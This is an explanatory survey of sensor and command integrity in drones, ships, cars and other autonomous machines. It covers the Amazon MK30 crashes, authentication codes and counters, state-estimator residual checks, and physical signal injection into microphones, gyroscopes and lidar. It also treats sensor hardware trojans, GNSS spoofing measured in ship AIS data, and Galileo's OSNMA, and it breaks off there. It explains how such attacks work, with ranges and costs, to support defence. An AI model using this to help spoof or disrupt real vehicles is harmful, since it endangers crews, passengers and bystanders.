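# Sensor and command integrity in autonomous physical systems

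## The sensing and control loop, and where it can be falsified

Autonomous physical systems are machines that measure their surroundings, decide what to do and act on the decision without a person steering each movement. Examples include driverless cars, drones, ships, factory robots and chemical plants. They depend on measurements from sensors and on commands to motors, valves and brakes, and a false measurement or command can do physical damage. The study of sensor and command integrity covers how false measurements and commands arise, how engineers detect or exclude them, and what a machine should do when an input is no longer reliable.

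Automatic control is much older than computers. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Cardenas, 2021) dates the steam governor to 1788 and the term "cyber-physical system" to 2006, when Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined it for machinery that networked computers sense and control. Early security research on these systems added a check that ordinary computer security lacked. Besides inspecting network traffic, a monitor can compare the machine's movement with what a model of its physics predicts.

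### Once round the loop

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone illustrates the problem. It carries up to 5 pounds (2.3 kg) within about 7.5 miles (12 km) of its base, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. It rises vertically on six propellers, cruises on its wings and drops the package from about 13 feet (4 m). When it returns to base, its software must determine whether it has landed.

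The physical quantity is the height above the pad. A lidar measures it by timing a laser pulse to the ground and back, which takes about 440 billionths of a second from 66 metres. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sensor as having a transducer that turns the physical stimulus into a weak electrical signal, circuits that amplify, filter and digitise that signal, and an interface that sends the number on. The number travels as a digital message to the flight computer, where a program called the state estimator combines it with other measurements into one estimate of height, speed and orientation. Decision logic compares the estimate with the conditions for "landed" and, if they hold, sends a command to stop the motors. The motors are the actuators, the parts that act on the world. Their action changes the height, and the loop repeats with the next measurement.

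On 16 December 2024, at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, an MK30 drone descending to its pad cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m) and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report based on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traced both crashes to false lidar readings that the software interpreted as a landing. A software update had made the lidars more prone to errors in rain. However, FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

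The drone's predecessor also had two metal prongs that pressed in on touchdown. One of Bloomberg's sources said the predecessor's software accepted a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon disputed that the prongs would have prevented the crashes and said it had found other ways to replicate the prongs' function.

### Four places for a falsehood to enter

The earliest point where the loop can be falsified is the physical stimulus. The sensor works as built, but something other than the height being measured produced the light it responds to. The same can happen with sound, magnetic fields or vibration. Xiao and colleagues cite microphones that register modulated laser light as speech.

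The next stage is the sensor and its calibration, the parameters that convert raw output into a physical quantity in a known frame and at a known time. A shifted mounting, a wrong offset or faulty sensor software produces a false reading even when the stimulus is genuine. Based on the NTSB's finding, the Pendleton case was a failure at this stage.

A correct sensor reading can still change on its way to the flight computer, or the computer can receive a reading the sensor never sent. Most modern vehicles link their safety-critical controllers through a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared line on which every device receives every message. CAN has no built-in message authentication (*Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems*, 2021), so any device on the line can impersonate another.

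Even if every sensor is right, an adversary can make the machine do the wrong thing by falsifying its commands. The adversary might forge an order from the ground station, alter the one that the flight computer sends to the motors, or tamper with the control program so that the genuine computer issues false orders.

A bad sensor and a bad link look alike to the flight computer. According to *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a mapping study of the research literature, an attack on an actuator can equally count as an attack on the link that leads to it. The remedy depends on which one is at fault, since protecting the link does not correct a sensor that sends wrong values.

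A false measurement can also spread through the loop. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, write the loop as measurements z, states x and control outputs u, and trace how a false z affects u and then later measurements. In one of their cases, false motion data triggered a camera's motion compensation when there was no motion to compensate. This blurred the image and led the recognition software to misclassify what was in it, although nobody had touched the camera. Feedback gives some protection because a control loop damps brief disturbances. Xiao and colleagues report that flight controllers withstand most oscillating disturbances of the gyroscope above about 5 hertz. A steady error is worse because the controller corrects for a deviation that does not exist. If a gyroscope, which measures rate of turn, reads one degree per second too high and nothing corrects it, the computed heading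 is 60 degrees out after a minute.

Jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, leaves the machine with no measurement. Xu and colleagues excluded it from their study partly because it is generally easy to detect.

### Faults and attacks

A fault is an error that no adversary caused, and engineers can often predict how it will behave. They can measure a sensor's noise on the bench and count how often a part fails. If a height sensor fails on one flight in 10,000, two such sensors that fail independently will both fail on one flight in 100 million. Engineers cannot calculate the odds of an attack this way, because the adversary chooses the moment, the sensor and the value, knowing what the defences check for.

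Cardenas argues that this is why security requires more than traditional safety engineering, whose protections generally assume independent, non-malicious failures. He cites work on power grids in which false data pass the bad-data check because they fit a plausible but false state of the grid. Another kind of attack repeatedly adds errors too small for the fault detector to flag, until the system reaches a dangerous condition. Grid operators also plan for the loss of any one component, but that plan assumes the protective equipment reacts as configured, and an intruder can change the configuration.

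How much an adversary must know to do this is less settled. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) assumes the attacker fully knows the system, the controller and the noise statistics, which is a sensible worst case for designing a detector. But *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) cites experiments on power-system control software in which attackers with limited knowledge of the model stayed undetected, so keeping the model secret is a weak defence.

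Some faults also violate the assumption that failures are independent. The two Pendleton drones went down four minutes apart after the same kind of false reading, so multiplying their separate failure rates would have given a far too low estimate of the chance of losing both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Faults and attacks can also have identical effects. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same failure of perception. A machine usually has to react before anyone knows whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

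### Five properties that fail separately

Accuracy is how close a measurement is to the true value. Accuracy alone fails when the weather lowers the air pressure by one hectopascal, because the barometer still measures the pressure correctly but the drone's altitude calculated from it is about 8 metres too high.

Integrity means that data have not changed since they were produced and, for a measurement, that it reflects the quantity measured. Integrity is the only property that fails when electrical noise flips one bit in a new, genuine and permitted command, so that "climb to 60 metres" arrives as "climb to 124 metres". A measurement can lack integrity even when its value is correct, as when a false satellite signal matches the true position at first and then drifts away.

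Authenticity means that a message comes from the sender it names. If a technician misconfigures a camera module so that it broadcasts a correct, current height under the lidar's identifier, only authenticity fails. Freshness means that the message is new. It fails when someone records a genuine "open the doors" command on Monday and retransmits it on Tuesday. Authorisation determines who may give which command, and when. A maintenance tablet that is permitted to stop the motors only on the ground violates authorisation if it sends a genuine, new stop command in mid-flight.

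### Tags, signatures and counters

A message authentication code (MAC) protects both the integrity and the authenticity of a message. The ground station and the drone hold the same secret key, a long random number. The station uses a publicly known function to compute a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The drone repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the two tags. If anyone has changed the message, the tags will not match. Someone without the key can only guess the right tag, and a 64-bit tag has about 18 billion billion possible values. A MAC does not encrypt the message, so anyone who intercepts it can still read it.

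Whoever can check a MAC can also make one. If five devices on the drone share a key, a valid tag proves only that one of the five sent the message. A digital signature removes this weakness by using two linked keys. The sender signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot produce a new one. An accident investigator can therefore verify a signed log without trusting the operator not to forge it. However, common signatures are larger than MACs, at 64 bytes or more, and take far more computation, which matters on a small controller that sends hundreds of messages a second.

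Neither method stops replay, the resending of a genuine recorded message, because the recording includes a valid tag. The usual defense is a counter. The sender numbers its messages and includes the number in the tag calculation, and the receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number is not higher. The receiver must keep that number through a restart, or old messages become valid again. A counter shows the order of messages but not their age. If an adversary blocks a command and delivers it ten minutes later, before any newer one has arrived, the receiver will still accept it. Commands that are safe only for a moment therefore also need a time stamp or an expiry time.

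The receiver must separately check whether the sender is authorised to give that command in the machine's present state. Cryptography also cannot verify the physical stimulus or the sensor's calibration. If the Pendleton lidars had added a cryptographic tag to every reading, the flight computer would have verified the tags and still stopped the motors.

### The estimator and its residual

What can catch a false but properly authenticated reading is a comparison with what the machine already knows about its own motion. The state estimator makes that comparison many times a second. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, documentation from an open-source autopilot project, explains the steps for an early filter on which the project's later ones build. Gyroscopes and accelerometers report rotation and acceleration. The filter adds these up over time to predict orientation,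 speed and position, and it keeps a running estimate of how uncertain the prediction has become. Left alone, the prediction is good for only a few seconds. When another sensor delivers a measurement, the filter takes the difference between measured and predicted values, called the residual (or innovation):

r = z − Hx̂

Here z is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted state, and H is the rule that converts a state into the reading the sensor should give. Suppose the filter estimates that the drone is 516 metres above sea level and the ground is at 450. For a lidar pointing straight down, H subtracts the ground height from the drone's height and predicts a reading of 66 metres. A reading of 65.8 gives a residual of −0.2 metres, and the filter shifts its estimate slightly, by more if the sensor is modelled as more accurate than the prediction. A reading of zero gives a residual of −66 metres.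 The filter can reject a measurement whose residual exceeds a set limit in magnitude, such as three times the expected spread.

The residual does not identify the cause of a mismatch. A reading of zero could come from a faulty lidar, a wrong height estimate, or ground that is 66 metres higher than the filter assumed. The comparison also needs a sound starting point. According to its documentation, PX4, another open-source autopilot, cannot automatically detect faulty satellite positions during startup because it has nothing yet to compare them with. A forged command may also leave the residual unchanged. PX4 predicts the drone's movement from motion sensors, so if the motors carry out a forged command, the prediction still matches the measurement. A monitor can detect an altered command only if it bases its prediction on the command the controller issued.

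Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate or one picture of the surroundings, often in the estimator. To estimate height, PX4 can use satellite navigation, air pressure, a range finder and cameras. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others, and a sensor that disagrees with the rest stands out. But fusion also makes sensors depend on each other. PX4 uses satellite height to correct the barometer's slow drift, so a slowly falsified satellite height could skew that correction. Sensors also don't all count equally. Xiao and colleagues cite an attack on a driving system that fused satellite, lidar and motion data. When the lidar and the motion sensors were both uncertain, the satellite position dominated, and a false one could determine the result.

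In the table, "yes" means that a defence addresses falsehoods entering at that place, not that it stops all of them.

| Kind of defence | Physical stimulus | Sensor and calibration | Message in transit | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding and filtering | Yes | No | Only interference on the wiring | Only interference on the wiring |
| Self-tests and calibration checks | No | Yes | No | No |
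| MAC or signature, with a counter | No | No | Yes | Yes, against forgery and replay |
| Authorisation rules | No | No | No | Yes, against a genuine sender who oversteps |
| Residual check | Large or sudden errors | Large or sudden errors | Large or sudden errors | Only changes made after the controller issued it |
| Redundant sensors | Unless the false signal reaches them all | Unless they share the fault | Unless they share the link | No |

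## How false physical signals enter sensors

A microphone is designed to respond to sound between about 20 and 20,000 hertz, but it also responds to ultrasound and to a laser beam whose brightness varies at an audible rate. In every case the output is a voltage that does not identify its cause. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, trace physical attacks on sensors to this limitation. If S is the genuine stimulus and S′ the false one, the transducer converts their sum into the output k·f(S + S′). The circuits behind it can separate the two stimuli only if the stimuli differ in a property the circuits can use, such as frequency or timing.

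Xiao and colleagues call a sensor's intended response "in-band" and every other response "out-of-band". An out-of-range signal is of the right physical kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone. A cross-field signal is of a different physical kind, such as light aimed at a microphone or sound aimed at a gyroscope. To find possible weaknesses, they list seven forms of energy (acoustic, optical, mechanical, thermal, magnetic, electromagnetic and electrical) and look for chains of conversions that end in an electrical signal. When a laser drives a microphone, for example, the light becomes heat, the heat causes movement, and the movement produces a voltage.

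Researchers use the term "out-of-band" in different ways. Barua and Al Faruque apply it only to frequency. According to Xiao and colleagues, the first survey of the subject, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, took the term from network communication.

Manufacturers rarely look for out-of-band responses. They mainly test accuracy under the intended stimulus, and standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover only certain frequencies. Xiao and colleagues note that datasheets therefore do not document these responses, so an engineer choosing a sensor has no easy way to learn about them.

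### In the transducer

Every transducer saturates, meaning that its output stops rising once the input passes a certain limit. A bright enough light holds an optical sensor at its maximum reading whatever is in front of it. Later processing cannot recover the true value, because every input above the limit gives the same output. Saturation usually blinds the sensor, but a machine that acts on the reading can still do harm. Barua and Al Faruque cite an experiment in which infrared light misled the optical sensor of a medical infusion pump, which could cause the pump to give a patient an overdose. A hood or coloured filter keeps out light from other directions or of other colours, but it does not stop a beam of the right colour from within the field of view.

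Resonance lets a much weaker signal through. Most drones and phones sense motion with micro-electro-mechanical (MEMS) chips, which contain a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration or rotation displaces the mass, and electrodes measure the displacement. Sound pushes on the mass too. If it exerts a force of amplitude F at angular frequency ω on a mass m whose natural frequency is ω₀, the mass swings with amplitude

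X = (F/m) / √((ω₀² − ω²)² + (ω₀ω/Q)²)

At the natural frequency ω₀, an oscillating force moves the mass Q times as far as a steady force of the same size would. Q is larger when there is less damping. With a Q of 100, a faint sound can look like a substantial movement. Far above ω₀, the mass hardly moves. *Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) puts the natural frequencies of accelerometers at several kilohertz and those of gyroscopes mostly in the ultrasonic range, which people can't hear.

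Designers can surround the chip with sound-absorbing material or change its resonant frequency. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several masses with different natural frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a single tone leaves at least one undisturbed. Fibre-optic gyroscopes, which measure rotation with light, have no such resonance. However, *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) found that drone developers had not adopted these defences because of the cost, processing load or hardware changes.

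Experimenters have used lasers to inject spoken commands into microphones from up to 25 metres away. Light also affects some pressure sensors by acting directly on their electrical elements. An opaque cover blocks the beam, but a microphone or barometer still needs an opening to the air.

Any shield has to admit the stimulus that the sensor measures, which can let in false signals too. Barua and Al Faruque point out that a strong enough magnetic field gets through even a thick shield, so no thickness is sufficient against every attacker. Shielding can also harm the machine. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that a complete metal enclosure around a drone's flight controller traps heat and degrades the circuits inside.

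### In the amplifier, filter and power supply

The transducer's signal passes through an amplifier and a low-pass filter, which removes frequencies above those the sensor should measure. The wires leading to the amplifier act as antennas and pick up radio waves best when they are about a quarter of a wavelength long. For a 25-centimetre wire, this corresponds to a frequency of about 300 megahertz. That is far above the frequencies a thermometer or pressure gauge measures, and an ideal amplifier and filter would remove it completely.

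Real amplifiers are slightly nonlinear. For an input x, the output is approximately

y = a₁x + a₂x²

where a₁ is the intended gain and a₂ is small. Suppose that x is an unwanted tone, A cos ωt. Squaring it gives a₂A²/2 + (a₂A²/2) cos 2ωt. The filter removes the part that oscillates at 2ω but passes the constant a₂A²/2, which in a temperature sensor reads as a change of temperature. With two tones, squaring also produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Ultrasound at 40,000 and 41,000 hertz thus produces a signal at 1,000 hertz, well within the range of speech. Because the signal is already at an ordinary frequency when it reaches the filter, the filter lets it through. Researchers have used this effect to give voice assistants commands that nobody in the room could hear.

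Saturation in the amplifier can have a similar result. Clipping only one side of an oscillation shifts its average away from zero, while clipping both sides equally does not. For example, if a sine wave swings between +1 and −1 volt and the amplifier clips it at +0.5 volts, the average becomes about −0.11 volts, and the filter passes that average on as a measurement.

Better filters and amplifiers with a more linear response reduce these effects. But filters only weaken unwanted frequencies, so a strong enough signal still partly gets through. They also cannot remove a false signal that has the same frequency as a genuine one, or restore a value lost to saturation. Designers can also measure the interference. Xiao and colleagues describe a dummy circuit that picks up radio interference just as the sensor does but does not respond to the quantity being measured, so any output from it indicates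 interference. Some designs also subtract the interference from the sensor's reading. Barua and Al Faruque note that subtraction is limited by the small distance between the two circuits and fails once the sensor has saturated.

The conductors inside a MEMS chip are only micrometres long, which makes them poor antennas. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why ordinary radio interference rarely disturbs such chips. The longer wires that connect a chip to the rest of the machine lack this protection.

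Interference can also arrive through the power supply. A fluctuating supply voltage changes the amplifier's output, and a signal on the ground line affects circuits that are not perfectly symmetrical. Voltage regulators that suppress fluctuations help, as do amplifiers that respond only to the difference between two wires, which cancels interference common to both. Xiao and colleagues rate redundancy as ineffective against this kind of interference because sensors often share a supply, so the same disturbance can reach every copy of the sensor. Some experimenters have injected signals through more than 10 metres of cable. According to Kim and colleagues, drone makers filter the power lines but not the lines that carry sensor data.

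### In the converter

The analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Take a 2,010-hertz tone and a converter that samples 1,000 times a second. Between one sample and the next, the tone completes 2.01 cycles, so each sample catches it one hundredth of a cycle later than the last. After 100 samples, or a tenth of a second, the recorded values have traced one full wave. The digital signal looks exactly like a 10-hertz oscillation. This effect, called aliasing, follows the rule

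f_alias = |f − k·f_s|

where f is the input frequency, f_s the sampling rate and k the whole number nearest to f/f_s. Here it gives |2,010 − 2 × 1,000| = 10 hertz.

A tone at exactly 2,000 hertz would produce a constant reading, a steady error that a control loop does not damp. In practice, the constant reading is hard to maintain. Tu and colleagues showed that a drift of Δ in the sampling rate shifts the apparent frequency by k times Δ. For a 20,000-hertz tone sampled at 200 hertz, k is 100, so a drift of 0.01 hertz shifts the apparent frequency by 1 hertz. Sensors sealed inside a product are harder to control than the exposed accelerometers used in earlier experiments, whose sampling the experimenters could observe.

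Tu and colleagues could still shape the resulting oscillation by adjusting the sound over time. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices they tested, and they gained some control over what 17 of them did. They drove the motor of a self-balancing scooter, moved the view in a virtual-reality headset and misled a navigation app. They tested consumer products from at most several metres away and assumed that an attacker could study an identical device beforehand.

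A filter ahead of the converter reduces aliasing. The other defence is to change when the converter samples. If the intervals are irregular, samples of the tone scatter like noise instead of tracing a slow wave. A converter can also take samples in pairs, half a resonant cycle apart. The disturbance then has opposite signs in the two samples and cancels when the converter averages them. Real movement is much slower, so it barely changes between the two samples. Barua and Al Faruque note that neither method removes a false signal that is constant or in the sensor's normal frequency range. An offset that the amplifier has already created therefore passes through unchanged.

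### False pulses at a lidar

Lidar spoofing does not depend on these imperfections. A lidar converts an echo's delay t into a distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a wall at 60 metres returns its echo after 400 nanoseconds. If a false pulse of the same wavelength arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the lidar records a point at 30 metres. Xiao and colleagues leave lidar spoofing out of their framework because the false pulse is in-band. A shield or filter that blocked it would also block real echoes.

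An attacker who adds enough false points to lidar data can make a nonexistent object appear or hide a real one. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, argue that rain makes both easier because the attacker needs significantly fewer false points. They also find that existing lidar defences have limitations in rain, so these defences may protect less well in rain than in dry-weather tests.

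The main hardware defence is to send the pulses at random times. False pulses in a fixed rhythm then appear at scattered distances and do not form a surface. An attacker can instead wait for each pulse and answer it, but the answer cannot arrive before an echo from the attacker's position would. Random timing therefore still allows false objects farther away than the attacker. It mainly prevents nearer ones, which are the most likely to trigger a car's emergency braking.

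Related schemes check for signals at moments when the sensor has sent none. Barua and Al Faruque report that other researchers bypassed one of these schemes, PyCRA, with a low-cost circuit. Such schemes also work only for sensors that emit their own signal, which excludes cameras, microphones and gyroscopes.

### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues compared the published experiments by range, cost, equipment size and the knowledge an attacker needs. The ranges below come from separate experiments, most of them done under favourable conditions.

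| Signal and target | Range | Cost and portability |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | Up to about 20 m | Mostly under $1,000; longer range means bulkier equipment |
| Sound on motion sensors and other non-acoustic sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Usually hard to carry |
| Laser on optical sensors | More than 10 m | Under $100 in the cheapest cases |
| Laser on microphones | Up to 25 m | $1,000 to $5,000; needs a stable mount at long range |
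| Radio waves on sensors and their wiring | Often 10 cm or less | Often more than $5,000, and bulky |

An attacker can blind an optical sensor or send ultrasound to a microphone without knowing the model, because all optical sensors saturate and all microphones are somewhat nonlinear. Sound affects a motion sensor only near its resonant frequency, and radio interference works only at frequencies that the sensor's wiring picks up. The attacker usually has to find these frequencies on an identical device. Movement makes attacks harder, since a drone flying at 10 metres a second crosses the 7.7-metre range in less than a second, and keeping a laser on a small moving sensor is harder still.

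Even a successful attack on a sensor may not affect the machine. Kim and colleagues asked the developers of three open-source drone autopilots why their software had no countermeasures. Some replied that newer hardware and well-tuned filters would stop the attacks, while others said hardware designers were responsible for the problem. Xiao and colleagues, looking from the hardware side, conclude that sensor design alone cannot remove the weaknesses and that the rest of the system must also provide protection.

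Kim and colleagues tested the developers' doubts. They tried six types of attack, including false satellite signals, both as researchers had demonstrated them and in a "worst case" version that nobody had shown in practice, such as disturbing every motion sensor on a drone at once. At first, six of the 12 attacks failed. The team then built a program that simulated the attacks while varying the type of vehicle, its sensors, software, settings and surroundings. After they met the conditions the program identified and tuned the attacks, 11 of the 12 succeeded.

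Many of the failures depended on the type of vehicle, its sensors and its software. Sound that crashed a drone did not affect a ground rover, which does not have to balance itself in the air. A drone with three gyroscopes could switch to an intact one when sound disturbed the others. Disturbing all three is difficult because different models resonate at different frequencies and the sound waves interfere with each other. In one comparison of flight software, PX4 crashed with one motion sensor disturbed, while ArduPilot stayed stable with all of them disturbed. PX4 had turned off the low-pass filters inside the sensor chips, and its own filters could track up to nine noise frequencies, compared with 72 for ArduPilot.

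To estimate how common the right conditions are, Kim and colleagues checked 30,059 logs from real users. On average, 57.08% of the configurations were vulnerable, but this figure includes undemonstrated worst cases, and all but 101 of the logs came from PX4. It also doesn't account for the cost of the equipment or the difficulty of getting close enough. For ArduPilot, the demonstrated sound attack could not have crashed any of the logged drones, while the worst-case version could have crashed 64.35%. Most of the practical danger from sound therefore depends on whether someone learns to disturb several different sensors together.

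The simulations agreed reasonably well with 33 attacks that the team carried out on real hardware, ten of them with sound. The team lacked the equipment to test interference on the sensors' data lines in this way. When an attacker knew enough about each drone to choose the best attack for it, the share of ArduPilot configurations that the attacker could crash rose from 21% to 75.3%.

### Weaknesses planted in the hardware

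An attacker who can reach a sensor before its owner installs it can build in a weakness instead of searching for one. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied hardware trojans in sensors, which are malicious changes to a circuit that stay inactive until a particular signal arrives. A dishonest designer, factory or repair shop could make these changes. In some of the prototypes, a small added circuit detects the trigger and replaces the sensor's output with a preset value. Others add almost nothing to the circuit and strengthen an ordinary imperfection, for example by making an amplifier clip more on one side.

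The researchers tested 14 modified sensors, including microphones, thermometers, light sensors and tilt sensors. Before the trigger, readings stayed within about 3% of those from unmodified sensors. The trigger worked in 82% to 100% of attempts. An infrared detector correctly registered all 47 people who passed it during a four-hour test, but after the trigger it could miss a person standing in front of it. Ultrasound could silence an unmodified microphone from 0.5 metres away and the modified one from 5.1 metres. One thermometer needed only longer wires, which widened the shift in its readings caused by radio interference from between −2.2 and +5.6 °C to between −11.6 and +27.1 °C.

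These results show that the method works in bench tests. Most of the prototypes were circuit boards connected to commercial sensors, and the effects on a car's brakes and an aircraft's flight were simulated. The study did not establish whether a finished implant would pass a careful inspection. Power consumption might reveal some implants, since it differed from normal by more than 10% in four of the 14 cases, but Wang and colleagues say that a sensor's consumption varies at least as much in ordinary use.

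Shielding can keep the trigger from reaching the sensor, within the usual limits of shielding. Buyers can also expose new sensors to unusual sounds, light and radio waves and watch for odd readings, but this test is likely to miss a trigger that requires a long or patterned signal. Measuring the circuit's electrical impedance can reveal added components but is much less likely to reveal a longer wire. It also requires measurements from a sensor known to be genuine for comparison.

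## Satellite navigation: false signals and their authentication

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, give drones, ships and cars their position and the time. Many of these machines have no other source of absolute position. The format of the radio signals is public, so an attacker can send a receiver false ones without exploiting any flaw in its circuits, as with lidar.

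### From travel time to position

GPS satellites orbit at an altitude of about 20,200 km (Mediate, 2026, *GPS Operations / Modernization Update*, US Space Force briefing). Each transmits a fast repeating pattern, the spreading code, and a much slower navigation message that gives the satellite's orbit and the time. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until it lines up with the received code. The shift gives the signal's travel time, about 67 milliseconds from a satellite overhead, and multiplying that by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite.

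The receiver's own clock isn't accurate enough for this. An error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres, so the receiver treats its clock error as another unknown. The measured distance to satellite j, called the pseudorange, is

ρ_j = ‖x_r − x_j‖ + c·b_r

where x_r is the receiver's position, x_j the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b_r the clock error. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. The navigation message supplies x_j, and the arrival time of the code supplies ρ_j. A false value in either one moves the computed position.

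Satellite navigation signals are easy to imitate because manufacturers need to know the format to build receivers, and most civil signals carry nothing that proves their origin. The signals are also so faint when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter nearby can easily be stronger. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, compares their power to that of a 20-watt light bulb spread across the entire Earth.

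Jamming leaves the receiver without a position. Spoofing replaces the genuine signals with counterfeits. The spoofer works the equation backwards, choosing a position and transmitting the signals that a receiver would pick up there. In rebroadcasting, which engineers call meaconing, the attacker receives genuine signals at one place and retransmits them. The detour adds the same delay τ to every signal, so the victim measures

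ρ_j = ‖x_a − x_j‖ + c·(b_r + τ)

where x_a is the position of the attacker's receiving antenna. The victim therefore computes the attacker's position instead of its own and takes the delay for an error in its clock. An attacker who can delay each satellite's signal separately can choose other positions too.

### Measuring spoofing at sea

Ships provide the best public evidence of how common spoofing is. Passenger ships and vessels above 300 gross tons must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts the ship's identity and the position from its satellite receiver. If a spoofer deceives the receiver, the transponder broadcasts the false position. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues at Georgia Tech (2026) searched for spoofing in worldwide AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early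 February 2025.

They first examined each ship separately. They used a state estimator to predict the ship's next position, assuming constant speed and heading between reports, and measured the distance to the reported position. A report counted as a violation if this distance exceeded 5 km, the speed exceeded 60 knots or the position was on land. Ordinary errors rarely reach 5 km, since reflected signals and timing errors cause deviations of up to a few hundred metres. They counted an anomalous episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window were violations.

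A broken transponder can also produce impossible movements, so the team then checked whether several ships were affected in the same area. For each episode, they drew a line from the last normal position to the next normal one. They grouped the points where the lines of several ships crossed, using a radius of 50 km. This is roughly how far a signal from a transmitter on land can travel to a ship before the curve of the Earth blocks it. For antenna heights h_t and h_r in metres, the limit in kilometres is about 4.12(√h_t + √h_r), or 26 to 64 km for typical heights.

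The search found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, and 31 areas where anomalies persisted or recurred. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Raymaker and colleagues consider the evidence of spoofing strong in at least 22 of the areas. They had outside corroboration for 13 of these and relied for the other nine on patterns alone, such as many ships jumping onto the same straight line at once. The signs were weaker in the remaining nine areas.

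Several checks support the method. It typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in 22 of the world's busiest ports, where no spoofing had been reported. It still identified all 31 areas when the team changed the 5 km limit to anything between 2 and 10 km. The ships in a typical area sailed under 30 different flags, so their crews are unlikely to have coordinated a deception. The team also reproduced two of the areas, in the Gulf of Mexico and the Baltic, from public data.

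Nobody has independent records of where all these ships really were. The outside corroboration is also loose, since for six areas in East Asia it rests on earlier spoofing in the same region. The number of ships affected is very uncertain too. For the Gulf of Mexico, the estimate ranges from 13 under the strict criteria to 1,196 if every violation counts. Raymaker and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because the method misses displacements under 5 km and interference with a single ship. It would therefore miss a spoofer that gradually steers one vessel a few hundred metres off course, which may be enough to put it on a reef.

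### The MSC Antonia and the Strait of Hormuz

In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea and remained aground for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped onto a straight line. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the accident to spoofing, though some of the trade reports they cite call this suspected or likely. They found the same false lines near Port Sudan in January 2025, matching the *Antonia*'s in latitude to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about a metre. On 21 January the bulk carrier *Charmous* jumped onto such a line, and at least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement. This suggests that the source was active months before the accident and that ships could have been warned.

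The same data showed persistent anomalies in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the war with Iran began there on 28 February 2026. The interference then grew enormously. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems* bases its count, for the first days of the war, on data from the tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence. On 10 March, Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reported more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours and false tracks running in straight lines towards the strait. An official advisory told crews to rely more on radar and visual navigation. In November, Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) put the number of affected ships at up to 1,000 a day.

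Ships that appear to sail in circles or across land are evidence of spoofing, because a jammed receiver has no position to report, although much of the press calls all of this jamming. It is less clear who is responsible. The engineer Todd Humphreys thinks Iran is almost certainly the source, according to Dnews' *Το GPS «τρελαίνει» τα πλοία στον Περσικό Κόλπο*, a Greek summary of a Scientific American article. The Insider says the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may also have been interfering with signals, possibly to protect themselves against satellite-guided weapons.

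An experienced captain whose screen shows the ship on land knows that something is wrong. Dnews reports that every other ship in the strait also broadcasts a false position, which is a harder problem. An autonomous ship that relied on AIS alone to avoid collisions would steer around ships that were not there.

An AIS position can be false without anyone having deceived a receiver, because the sender can put an invented position into the message. A better satellite receiver would not prevent this. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (23 November 2026) described an Iranian tanker with no previous track whose signal showed it sailing past a US blockade. Raymaker and colleagues describe the sanctioned tanker *Hyperion*, which reported positions on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported nothing unusual.

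### How Galileo authenticates its navigation data

Galileo's Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver check that the navigation message comes from Galileo and that nobody has changed it. The service became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

The usual authentication methods, MACs and digital signatures, don't suit a satellite that broadcasts to billions of receivers. An ordinary MAC would put the secret key in every receiver, where someone could extract it, and signatures take up too much room. Simon (2026) explains in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* that a satellite has space for only 600 bits of OSNMA data every 30 seconds. One signature of the type Galileo uses fills 512 of them.

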